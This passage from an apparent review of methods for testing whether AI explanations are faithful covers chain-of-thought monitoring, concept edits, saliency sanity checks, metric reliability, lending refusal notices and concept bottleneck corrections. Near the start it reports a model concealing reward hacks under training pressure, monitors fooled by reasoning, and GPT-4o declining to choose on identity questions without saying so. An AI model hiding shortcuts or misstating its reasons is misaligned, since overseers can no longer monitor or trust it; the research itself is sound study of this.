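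The 61% drop is in vocabulary, not in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed. If hacks increased by 26%, as their telltale features did, the number the model openly discussed fell by only about 10%, while the number of hacks it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though it comes from comparing two runs.

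Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi thinks indirect pressure may still be making the reasoning harder to monitor. A faithfulness rate measured before further training may therefore not apply afterwards.

### Editing one concept at a time

A tester can also look for influences already present in the question. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

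Their full method turns this comparison into a score:

1. A helper language model lists the concepts in a question, such as each person's age or wealth.
2. The helper rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed and the rest left alone.
3. The model under test answers the original and every edited version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The tester calculates how much each edit shifts the distribution of answers, and how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.
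5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two quantities across the question's concepts, from −1 to 1.

The shift in step 4 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

effect of a concept = average over edits of KL(answers after the edit ‖ original answers)

One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements, the other double-checks the oven, and the model must pick which of them is generally incompetent. In the table, "effect" is the shift in the answers and "cited" is the share of explanations implying that the concept mattered.

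| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | Cited | GPT-4o: effect | Cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the men's wealth was removed from the question, it often picked the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identity, and that the model omits this from its explanations.

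The scores are less informative than the rows above them. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 although its explanations almost never mention wealth, the second-largest influence on its answers. Claude's three effects all round to 0.03, so its answers barely depended on any of the concepts and there is almost no variation for the correlation to capture. Because each question has so few concepts, the method also uses data from the rest of the dataset, but the intervals are still very wide, from −0.92 to 0.28 for GPT-4o and from −0.18 to 1.00 for Claude.

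Averages over 30 questions are somewhat more reliable. On the social-bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. These models are now old, and the uncertainty intervals overlap too much to rank them with much confidence.

On a question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental status affected Claude's answers far more than any other concept the paper shows (an effect of 0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

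Even the score for one question summarises 50 explanations for the original and 50 more for each edited version, so it doesn't show whether a particular explanation is faithful. The effects can help readers judge a single explanation. If wealth has a large effect on the answers and the explanation doesn't mention wealth, it has left out something important.

Editing one concept at a time can miss effects, just as removing one feature at a time from the loan model makes missed payments and short history each appear to have no effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mishandle correlated concepts and suggest editing several together.

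### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation of one decision ought to help a reader guess what the model would do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

1. The model answers a yes/no question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
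2. The tester picks a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Another language model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the tester checks both guesses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

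If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Using real cases avoids the strange inputs that artificial edits can produce. Changing two features at once can reveal some joint effects that single edits miss.

The gain on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, depending on the model. It averaged 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about a self-driving car.

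This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but weaker evidence that they report what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations written by a different model that had chosen the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Predictors gained more from a model's own explanations in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues attribute to privileged self-knowledge. But the other model's explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it does not depend on access to the model's own workings.

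For the ten models with figures in the paper, about 6% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men, contrary to that principle.

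A model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly, so some wrong guesses don't reflect a flaw in the explanation. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the model's explanations.

The positive result may not hold outside classification tasks like these. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar comparison on open-ended explanations of model behaviour, with five predictors ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did not help the predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, they gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones. The paper suggests that the difference in tasks may explain why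 its results conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the test in training. The prompt tells the model that a simulator will use its reasoning to predict its other answers. A good score with this prompt may not carry over to ordinary use, where the model isn't told this.

Written reasoning can also mislead a reader who is looking for misconduct. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra, and reports that it missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or an explanation for the difference. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors find problems.

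In principle, a tester could check a single explanation by varying the applicant's file in many ways and seeing whether the loan model's stated reason predicts its decisions. But the published scores average over many explanations, and Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

### Attribution graphs and other internal evidence

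An attribution graph explains a model's output on one prompt without using anything the model writes about itself. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in March 2025. They train a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of features that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas". The graph shows which features were active on the prompt and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the output. Error terms account for any difference between the substitute and the original, so the graph can account for the output exactly while leaving part of it uninterpreted.

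When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The researchers checked this path in the original model by replacing the activity for "Texas" with activity for "California", which changed the answer to Sacramento. This kind of check directly tests the explanation of one prompt, but it covers only the parts of the graph that the researchers chose to change.

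The same research found a written explanation that was wrong. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

The method is far from routine use. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also do not explain the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between words, so a correct path can still leave out why the model picked up a piece of information.

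*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes VERITAS, an automated check that translates the model's internal activity at each word of its reasoning into readable terms, then trains a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. It can assess a single chain of thought without planting a hint in it. The classifier learns from examples already labelled faithful or unfaithful, so mistakes in those labels can carry over to its results.

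## How far the tests themselves can be trusted

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often gave conflicting reasons for the same prediction. Practitioners in the study often resolved these conflicts with rules of thumb. Faithfulness metrics, which ought to be a better way to choose, are numerous and also disagree with each other. In *Unifying VXAI* (2026), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

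A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Checking this directly requires knowing the true reasons for a prediction, which the explanation is meant to supply. Researchers have therefore tested metrics and explainers on models whose predictions have known reasons. They have also scrambled models to see whether the explanations change, and checked whether metrics give consistent results.

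### Models with known reasons

A test on invented data can give a faithful explanation a bad mark. Suppose a researcher invents loan applicants who default whenever they have missed payments or a short credit history, trains a model on them, and marks each explanation by whether it names those two features. If nearly all the invented defaulters also use most of their credit limit, the model may learn to rely on credit use instead. An explanation that named credit use would then get a bad mark even though it correctly described the model.

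Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reduced this risk with tasks that a model cannot do well without the planted evidence. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, so a correct map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In the paper's examples, both gradient methods they tried highlighted the right object.

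Their second task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. The maps they show again highlight that photograph. But this network was only about 77% accurate, so it is less certain that the network always relied on the planted evidence.

A researcher can avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read, but the results may not apply to larger models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tried generating images by fixed rules so that they would know the correct saliency maps. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not match those from more complex ones.

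People can disagree about the right explanation of a prediction even when they know the model's full formula. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) follows earlier benchmarks in treating the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation for every input. Six metrics that compare explanations with these coefficients disagreed significantly with one another. The coefficients are also a debatable standard. If a bank's score is 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.5B, where B is missed payments, the coefficient of B is 0.5 for everyone. For an applicant who has never missed a payment, the Shapley value of B relative to a clean record is 0. Both numbers are correct, but the Shapley value would be an error by this standard.

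*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tries to match the known answers to the tested model's behaviour, not just to the data. It reports significant limitations in nine widely used explainers.

### Scrambling the model

A network's parameters contain what it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised an image classifier's parameters layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the new saliency map with the original after each step.

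A second test compares maps from two networks, one trained on the true labels of the images and the other trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it traces the output back through the network. The maps from the two failed methods barely changed however much of the network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without a model.

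The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. Its map of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs were so disrupted that the signed map's correlation with the original fell to about zero.

Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that reversed every correct ranking would still pass, because its explanations would still change with the model. It would also keep its score on SenC.

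A method's failure on a test can also be misleading. Yona and Greenfeld point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so the maps for a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, and both may be right. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. On this task, the Guided Backpropagation maps for the trained and random networks clearly differed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original failure may have come from the choice of task, and that a carefully designed version of the test may be too weak to separate the methods.

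In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise score close to the best possible on these checks under a common measure of image similarity, because two independent noise patterns have almost nothing in common. The checks therefore favour plain gradients, which tend to be noisy.

The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful explanation should still give the lake no importance after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still correlated.

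Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a deletion test that replaced patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test, but substantially better on the deletion test. We can't tell from this conflict which test is at fault, since blurred patches can also create unfamiliar images.

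In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revisions to these checks. The first averages the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce noise. This narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explained only a small part of the differences.

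The second revision randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

The complexity formula is the one Pereira and colleagues used, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, but here pᵢ is the share of pixels whose attributions fall in the i-th value range. A positive score is good because the explanation of a random network should look more random. None of the ten methods was consistently the best across four combinations of network and dataset, and none gave fully random explanations when the network became fully random.

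This version avoids comparing two maps, but it ignores where the attributions are. Shuffling a map's values across its pixels leaves every pᵢ the same, so a correct map and a shuffled copy get the same score.

### Consistency from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their checks from psychological testing, where a test should give similar results whoever administers it. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks several explainers, and measured how well the examiners agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

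α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means that the metric ranks the explainers identically on every image, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.

They used one network, with 86% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images, and all 10,000 test images. The explainers were SHAP and three other methods, with an edge detector as a baseline. Two of the metrics delete pixels in order and average the drop in the score, one starting with the most important pixels and the other with the least important. The third replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the drops with the attributions. The table gives the alphas, with 100 pixels deleted for the first two metrics:

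| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Even the highest alpha, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is that high partly because the edge detector consistently ranked near the bottom on that metric. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered alpha to 0.22.

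When the least important pixels were changed first, the edge detector was among the best performers. It uses no information about the network, so faithfulness cannot explain its success. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it gives low importance to large blocks of plain colour, and changing those removes little information that the network uses.

The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. For SHAP, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and deletion from the most important pixel was 0.00, and the highest for any explainer was 0.34. The two deletion orders correlated at between 0.11 and 0.77. These positive correlations indicate disagreement, because a high score is good for one order and bad for the other. The images on which an explainer did well by one metric were often those on which it did badly by the other. This assumes that the published correlations use the raw scores,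 since the paper mentions no reversal. A likely cause is that the model's score drops easily for some images, whichever pixels are deleted first.

A metric can have a low alpha without being noisy, because an explainer can be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Removing one feature at a time, for example, explains the loan model correctly for only some applicants, so its rank would vary between applicants even under a perfect metric.

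Tomsett and colleagues present their results to show that metrics can be unreliable, not to estimate how often they are. Others have since adopted their approach. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses both alpha and the correlations between metrics, while *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes how the networks are trained to make the rankings more consistent. Changing the training may make the benchmark more stable, but its results then describe explanations of networks trained that way.

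### Checks from 2023 to 2026

MetaQuantus, which Hedström and others introduced in 2023, checks whether a metric's scores stay nearly the same under small disturbances and change under disruptive ones. It tests reliability more broadly than alpha does, but a metric could pass while consistently measuring something other than faithfulness.

A 2025 study of fidelity metrics by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that removal tests can be unfair when they remove more information for one explainer than for another. An explainer that spreads high scores over many words may cause a large drop simply because more of the text disappears. The paper proposes adjusting for the expected loss.

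Some explainers pass a test by construction. Sarpong and Commey give the example of checking whether attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. Any method designed to make them add up, such as SHAP, passes trivially.

A single set of attributions can also pass one test and fail another. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), researchers strengthened or weakened each of 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with the attributions. For a linear classifier built on these features, SHAP's correlation with the effects was 0.256 for importance but −0.054 for direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.410 for direction. SHAP's result for direction fits the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues that an attribution's sign need not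 show which way the output will move.

Changing the features at only the last word fragment gave higher importance scores than changing them throughout the text. With a small neural network instead of the linear classifier, only the narrower change gave a statistically significant result.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that every metric come with a standard record of the property it is meant to measure, the evidence that it works, its known failures and the cases where its results differ from those of other metrics. A user could learn from such a record that an edge detector can get the best score on the least-important-first test, but not which metric to choose.

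### Rebuilding the output from concepts

Some explanations of image classifiers use concepts instead of pixels. The explanation method finds recurring patterns in the network's internal activity, such as one that responds to car tyres, and scores how important each is to the prediction. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, the network does not have to compute its answer from these concepts.

Testing such an explanation requires a surrogate, a formula that turns the concepts and their importances back into a prediction, which is then compared with the network's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), argue that deleting concepts is not an adequate substitute for this comparison. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may change the others, and can put the network in a state that never occurs with real images.

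They also criticise the surrogates in two earlier measures, which came with the explainers ICE and ConceptSHAP. Both surrogates rebuild the network's internal activity from the concepts and pass it through the rest of the original network. The ConceptSHAP surrogate also adds a trained network with about a million parameters. A person reading the explanation cannot do this calculation in their head. Neither surrogate uses the concept importances, so wrong importances cannot lower the score. Both measures also assess errors on only one class.

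SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness) calculates each class score by multiplying the strength of each concept by its importance and adding up the results. It then gives two errors. The first is the average error in the class scores. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they do not overlap.

Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures on a case with a known answer. A network's last layer is linear, so its own weights are a perfect explanation of that layer. They then replaced the importances with random values, and finally the concepts as well. A good measure should get worse at each step:

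| Explanation | ICE measure: same top class | ConceptSHAP measure: same top class | SURF: same top class | SURF: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Only SURF got worse both times. The ICE measure could not detect random importances, and the ConceptSHAP measure appeared to improve when everything was random. This improvement is less clear than it looks, because another ConceptSHAP error rose from 1.27 to 181.7 at the same step, and a version trained differently stayed at about 6% throughout. SURF had an advantage because its surrogate has the same form as the last layer, which served as the perfect explanation.

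Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven explainers on photographs of objects, with five concepts per class. The last row repeats the random explanation from the previous check, which used the same network:

| Explainer | Error in class scores | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
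| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Even the best, the sparse autoencoder, put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. On a separate age-estimation task, its answers differed from the network's by an average of 3.67 years, compared with 32.6 for CDISCO.

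Four of the explainers had larger errors in the class scores than random concepts did, yet two of them, CRAFT and ICE, usually led to the right class. One possible reason is that SURF treats importances as weights that should add up to the class score. CRAFT gets its importances from a sensitivity analysis, which could rank concepts correctly without providing usable weights. A low SURF score therefore shows that a reader cannot rebuild the output by simple addition, but the ranking of concepts may still be right. SURF also covers only the last layer, so it cannot test explanations of earlier layers.

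### Open choices or measurement errors

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of why faithfulness metrics conflict. They show that a metric has to fix which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rebuilt eight metrics in this form, including these five:

| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combined by |
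|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes from a set the tester chooses | The score changes by the forecast amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced, all of one size | Larger forecasts go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The score drops | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale removed | The score stays high | Average |
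| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored in turn | The score is high | Average |

Two metrics could conflict because they rest on different ideas of faithfulness, because they make the same idea precise in different ways, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second reason best explains the differences among the eight metrics. For example, requiring a rationale to be accurate does not settle whether it claims that its features were needed for the prediction or that they were enough to produce it. In their view, a tester should therefore ask which reading suits how people will use the explanation.

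The loan model supports this view. Its formula is known, every combination of features describes an ordinary applicant, and no sampling is involved. The rationale that scores best on comprehensiveness still differs from the one that scores best on sufficiency, and better measurement could not remove that conflict.

The image experiments are harder to fit into the account. The choice between average and random replacement colours doesn't depend on what an explanation claims, yet it more than halved the highest alpha that Tomsett and colleagues found. With the same metric and order of deletion, scores under the two colour schemes correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77. This looks like measurement error, though Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement value could be a matter of either meaning or measurement, depending on the setting.

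Their argument from the rebuilt formulas is also weaker than it seems. They reason that since each formula defines a different quantity exactly, the metrics are not imperfect measures of one quantity. But different formulas can be attempts to measure the same thing, just as pulse and breathing rate are different quantities that can both serve as imperfect measures of how hard a person is exercising.

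The choice of metrics may also hide disagreement about the concept. All eight use only the model's outputs, and the framework excludes any test that examines internal computation or retrains the model. The comparison therefore leaves out Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which concerns the reasoning process. The finding that the eight share one standard of accuracy follows partly from how Shanklin and colleagues selected them.

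*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a way to tell legitimate choices in test design from errors. It defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a chosen set of input changes and a tolerance for error. It leaves that choice open, much as Shanklin and colleagues do, but also requires that the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Blanking out most of an image would fail this requirement for an ordinary classifier, whatever the explanation was for.

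When metrics conflict, a tester can repeat the calculation with more samples or more realistic replacement values. If the conflict shrinks, at least part of it was measurement error. If it remains when the calculation is exact and the inputs are ordinary, the metrics measure different things. Both kinds of conflict occur, so the account by Shanklin and colleagues is a good guide to choosing a metric but does not make the chosen metric reliable.

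### The reasons in a refusal notice

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Congress introduced this requirement in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and partly to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors. A rule called Regulation B puts the requirement into effect.

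In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the duty to give accurate reasons applied equally to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed another part of Regulation B, but the notice requirement and its official interpretation remain in force.

Under the official interpretation, the reasons in the notice must be accurate, so a lender may not give plausible reasons that played no part in the decision. The notice must include every factor that was a principal reason, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lenders may choose their own method for selecting reasons.

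The Wells Fargo procedure uses Shapley values to pick the reasons given in a notice. It groups related features into factors, such as several measures of credit history, uses an approved applicant's profile as the reference, and lists the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this is equivalent to ranking the notices by a version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure can therefore always pick the notice that scores best on that metric, so a good score is not independent evidence that the reasons are right.

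Which approved profile to use as the reference is an open question. Shanklin and colleagues favour one close to the approval threshold, because the applicant wants to know where they fell short of the standard. In the loan model, the approved applicant closest to the threshold has a low income and no other risk factor. With that applicant as the reference, low income has a Shapley value of 0 and does not appear on the notice. With a clean record as the reference, a notice with room for three reasons would list low income, although it did not affect the refusal. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a profile near the threshold, but its published example uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

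The law does not clearly require the closer profile. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, which supports Shanklin and colleagues' choice. The other uses the average among all applicants. Both examples suit a scorecard that gives each factor its own points, but the loan model has no separate points for missed payments and short history, because only the larger of the two counts.

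How to treat joint effects is also unsettled. A notice based on Shapley values can omit the factor whose correction would help the applicant most, and the regulation does not specify how to rank such factors. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of helping applicants is a reason not to use the Shapley ranking, but that it does not provide a rule to replace it. They leave the other two parts of the metric, the favourable response and the way of combining results, to future work.

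The law can still rule out a bad method even if it doesn't specify the best one. If the bank ranked reasons by the effect of changing each factor alone, its notice would omit both missed payments and short history, which would be hard to reconcile with the ban on leaving out a principal reason.

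## What happens when wrong concepts are corrected

Refusal notices exist partly so that applicants can point out errors. In a concept bottleneck model, which computes its answer from human-named concepts, a person can also correct a wrong concept inside the model. Most of the experiments measure only whether such corrections make the answers more accurate, not whether they make the explanations more reliable.

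### One correction, step by step

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design and tested it on two tasks. One was grading osteoarthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 data points. Their model has two parts. The first, g, is an image network that turns the x-ray x into ten concept values, for features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second, f, is a small network that receives only those ten values and outputs the grade:

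ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

A correction works as follows:

1. The model predicts the ten concept values and a grade.
2. Someone chooses a concept and looks up its true value.
3. They put the true value in place of the predicted one and leave the other nine alone.
4. The second part, f, computes a new grade from the edited list.

Neither part of the model changes, so it will treat the next x-ray exactly as it would have before.

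In the experiment, a program made the corrections using the true values from the dataset's labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error (the root-mean-square distance from the true grade) from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of these labels came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, though they say only careful studies with people could establish this. The true values were also likely to help because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade.

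The other task was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour. Here f takes raw scores instead of yes/no values, so a correction sets an attribute's score to a typical high or low value from training. The program corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only if that part of the bird was visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of attributes.

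The benefit of correcting concepts depended on how Koh and colleagues had trained the model. When f had learned from true concept values, the model was the most accurate once all ten x-ray concepts were corrected, but slightly less accurate than the alternatives when none were. One x-ray model, trained with too little weight on predicting the concepts accurately, became slightly less accurate when its concepts were corrected.

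### Three claims in one

The claim that corrections improve explanations can mean that the list of concepts describes the input more accurately, that the answer becomes more accurate, or that the explanation becomes more faithful to the model. A correction can do one of these without the others.

Suppose the bank's concept model reads an applicant's account statements and predicts low income and missed payments, but not a short history. The score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the bank refuses. A loan officer finds that the missed payments belong to someone else and changes that entry to "no". The score falls to 0.3, and the bank approves the loan.

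The corrected list is truer of the applicant, but the new decision is more accurate only if the applicant repays. The list is no more faithful than before, because the original, though false about the applicant, correctly described why the model refused. The corrected list describes a different decision made by the same formula. If the applicant also had a short history, the same correction would make the list truer but leave the score at 0.8.

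A false correction can even lead a model to the right answer. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the bird dataset. Because the dataset's attribute labels are noisy, researchers usually give every bird of a species the value that most photographs of that species have. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, so the few with white underparts are labelled black too. If the model correctly predicts white for one of these birds, changing the value to black can lead it to the right species, while leaving it as white can lead it to a wrong one.

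Most experiments measure only the second claim. The replacement values are copied from the dataset's labels, so whether they describe the input more accurately depends on how good those labels are. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on these models. Six have concept labels with annotator errors or uncertainty, including the bird dataset, which 72 of the papers use.

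### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so which concepts they check matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing them on the bird dataset. Correcting attributes in random order took 43 corrections per photograph to halve the error, while starting with those whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5 took 12.

Another rule estimates how much correcting each concept is likely to change the answer. Suppose the bank's model gives low income a probability of 0.55, missed payments 0.8 and short history close to 0, and rounds these to yes, yes and no. Low income is the more uncertain entry, but correcting an error in it would change the score by only 0.2, so the expected change is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. For missed payments, the expected change is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and only that correction could reverse the refusal. Shin and colleagues' version compares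 whole probability distributions instead of scores. It did best on a dataset of skin conditions, though its lead over random order was smaller than the gains on birds.

Correcting every concept reduced the error on birds to 0%, but the error on skin conditions stayed at around 29%. Errors can remain when relevant concepts are missing. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant concepts in synthetic data, the error was still about 13% after they corrected all the others.

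Skirzyński and colleagues studied the same problem with pictures of invented robots, using a known rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts. A standard concept bottleneck model that used the rule's concepts was 84.5% accurate, while an ordinary network without concepts was 88% accurate. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised the concept model's accuracy to 91.8%, and allowing corrections to every concept raised it only to 92.0%.

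They then replaced the perfect corrector with a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. With at most one correction per robot, accuracy was 88.6%. With no limit it fell to 86.0%, presumably because the expert overwrote more correct values. A language model answered about as many concepts correctly as the expert, but its corrections left accuracy at 83.9% with one correction and 83.6% with no limit, both lower than with no corrections. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its corrections will be.

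A second list of concepts left out some types of foot, as a list drawn up from a limited sample might. Even after perfect corrections, the model using this list reached only 85.7% accuracy, less than the ordinary network. It was right about 92% of the robots whose type of foot was on the list and 77% of the others, because people could not correct the missing concepts.

Corrections can also let a model handle more cases without a full review. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check Sudoku boards for rule violations and pass a board to a person when they could not reach 99% accuracy. On blurry images, the standard concept model classified 58.8% of boards alone. When a person checked up to three of the 27 concepts on each deferred board, the model classified 70.6%, or 66.6% after a deduction for the checks. Checking every concept raised the share to 88.5%, but the larger deduction cancelled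 out the benefit.

### Corrections that give away the answer

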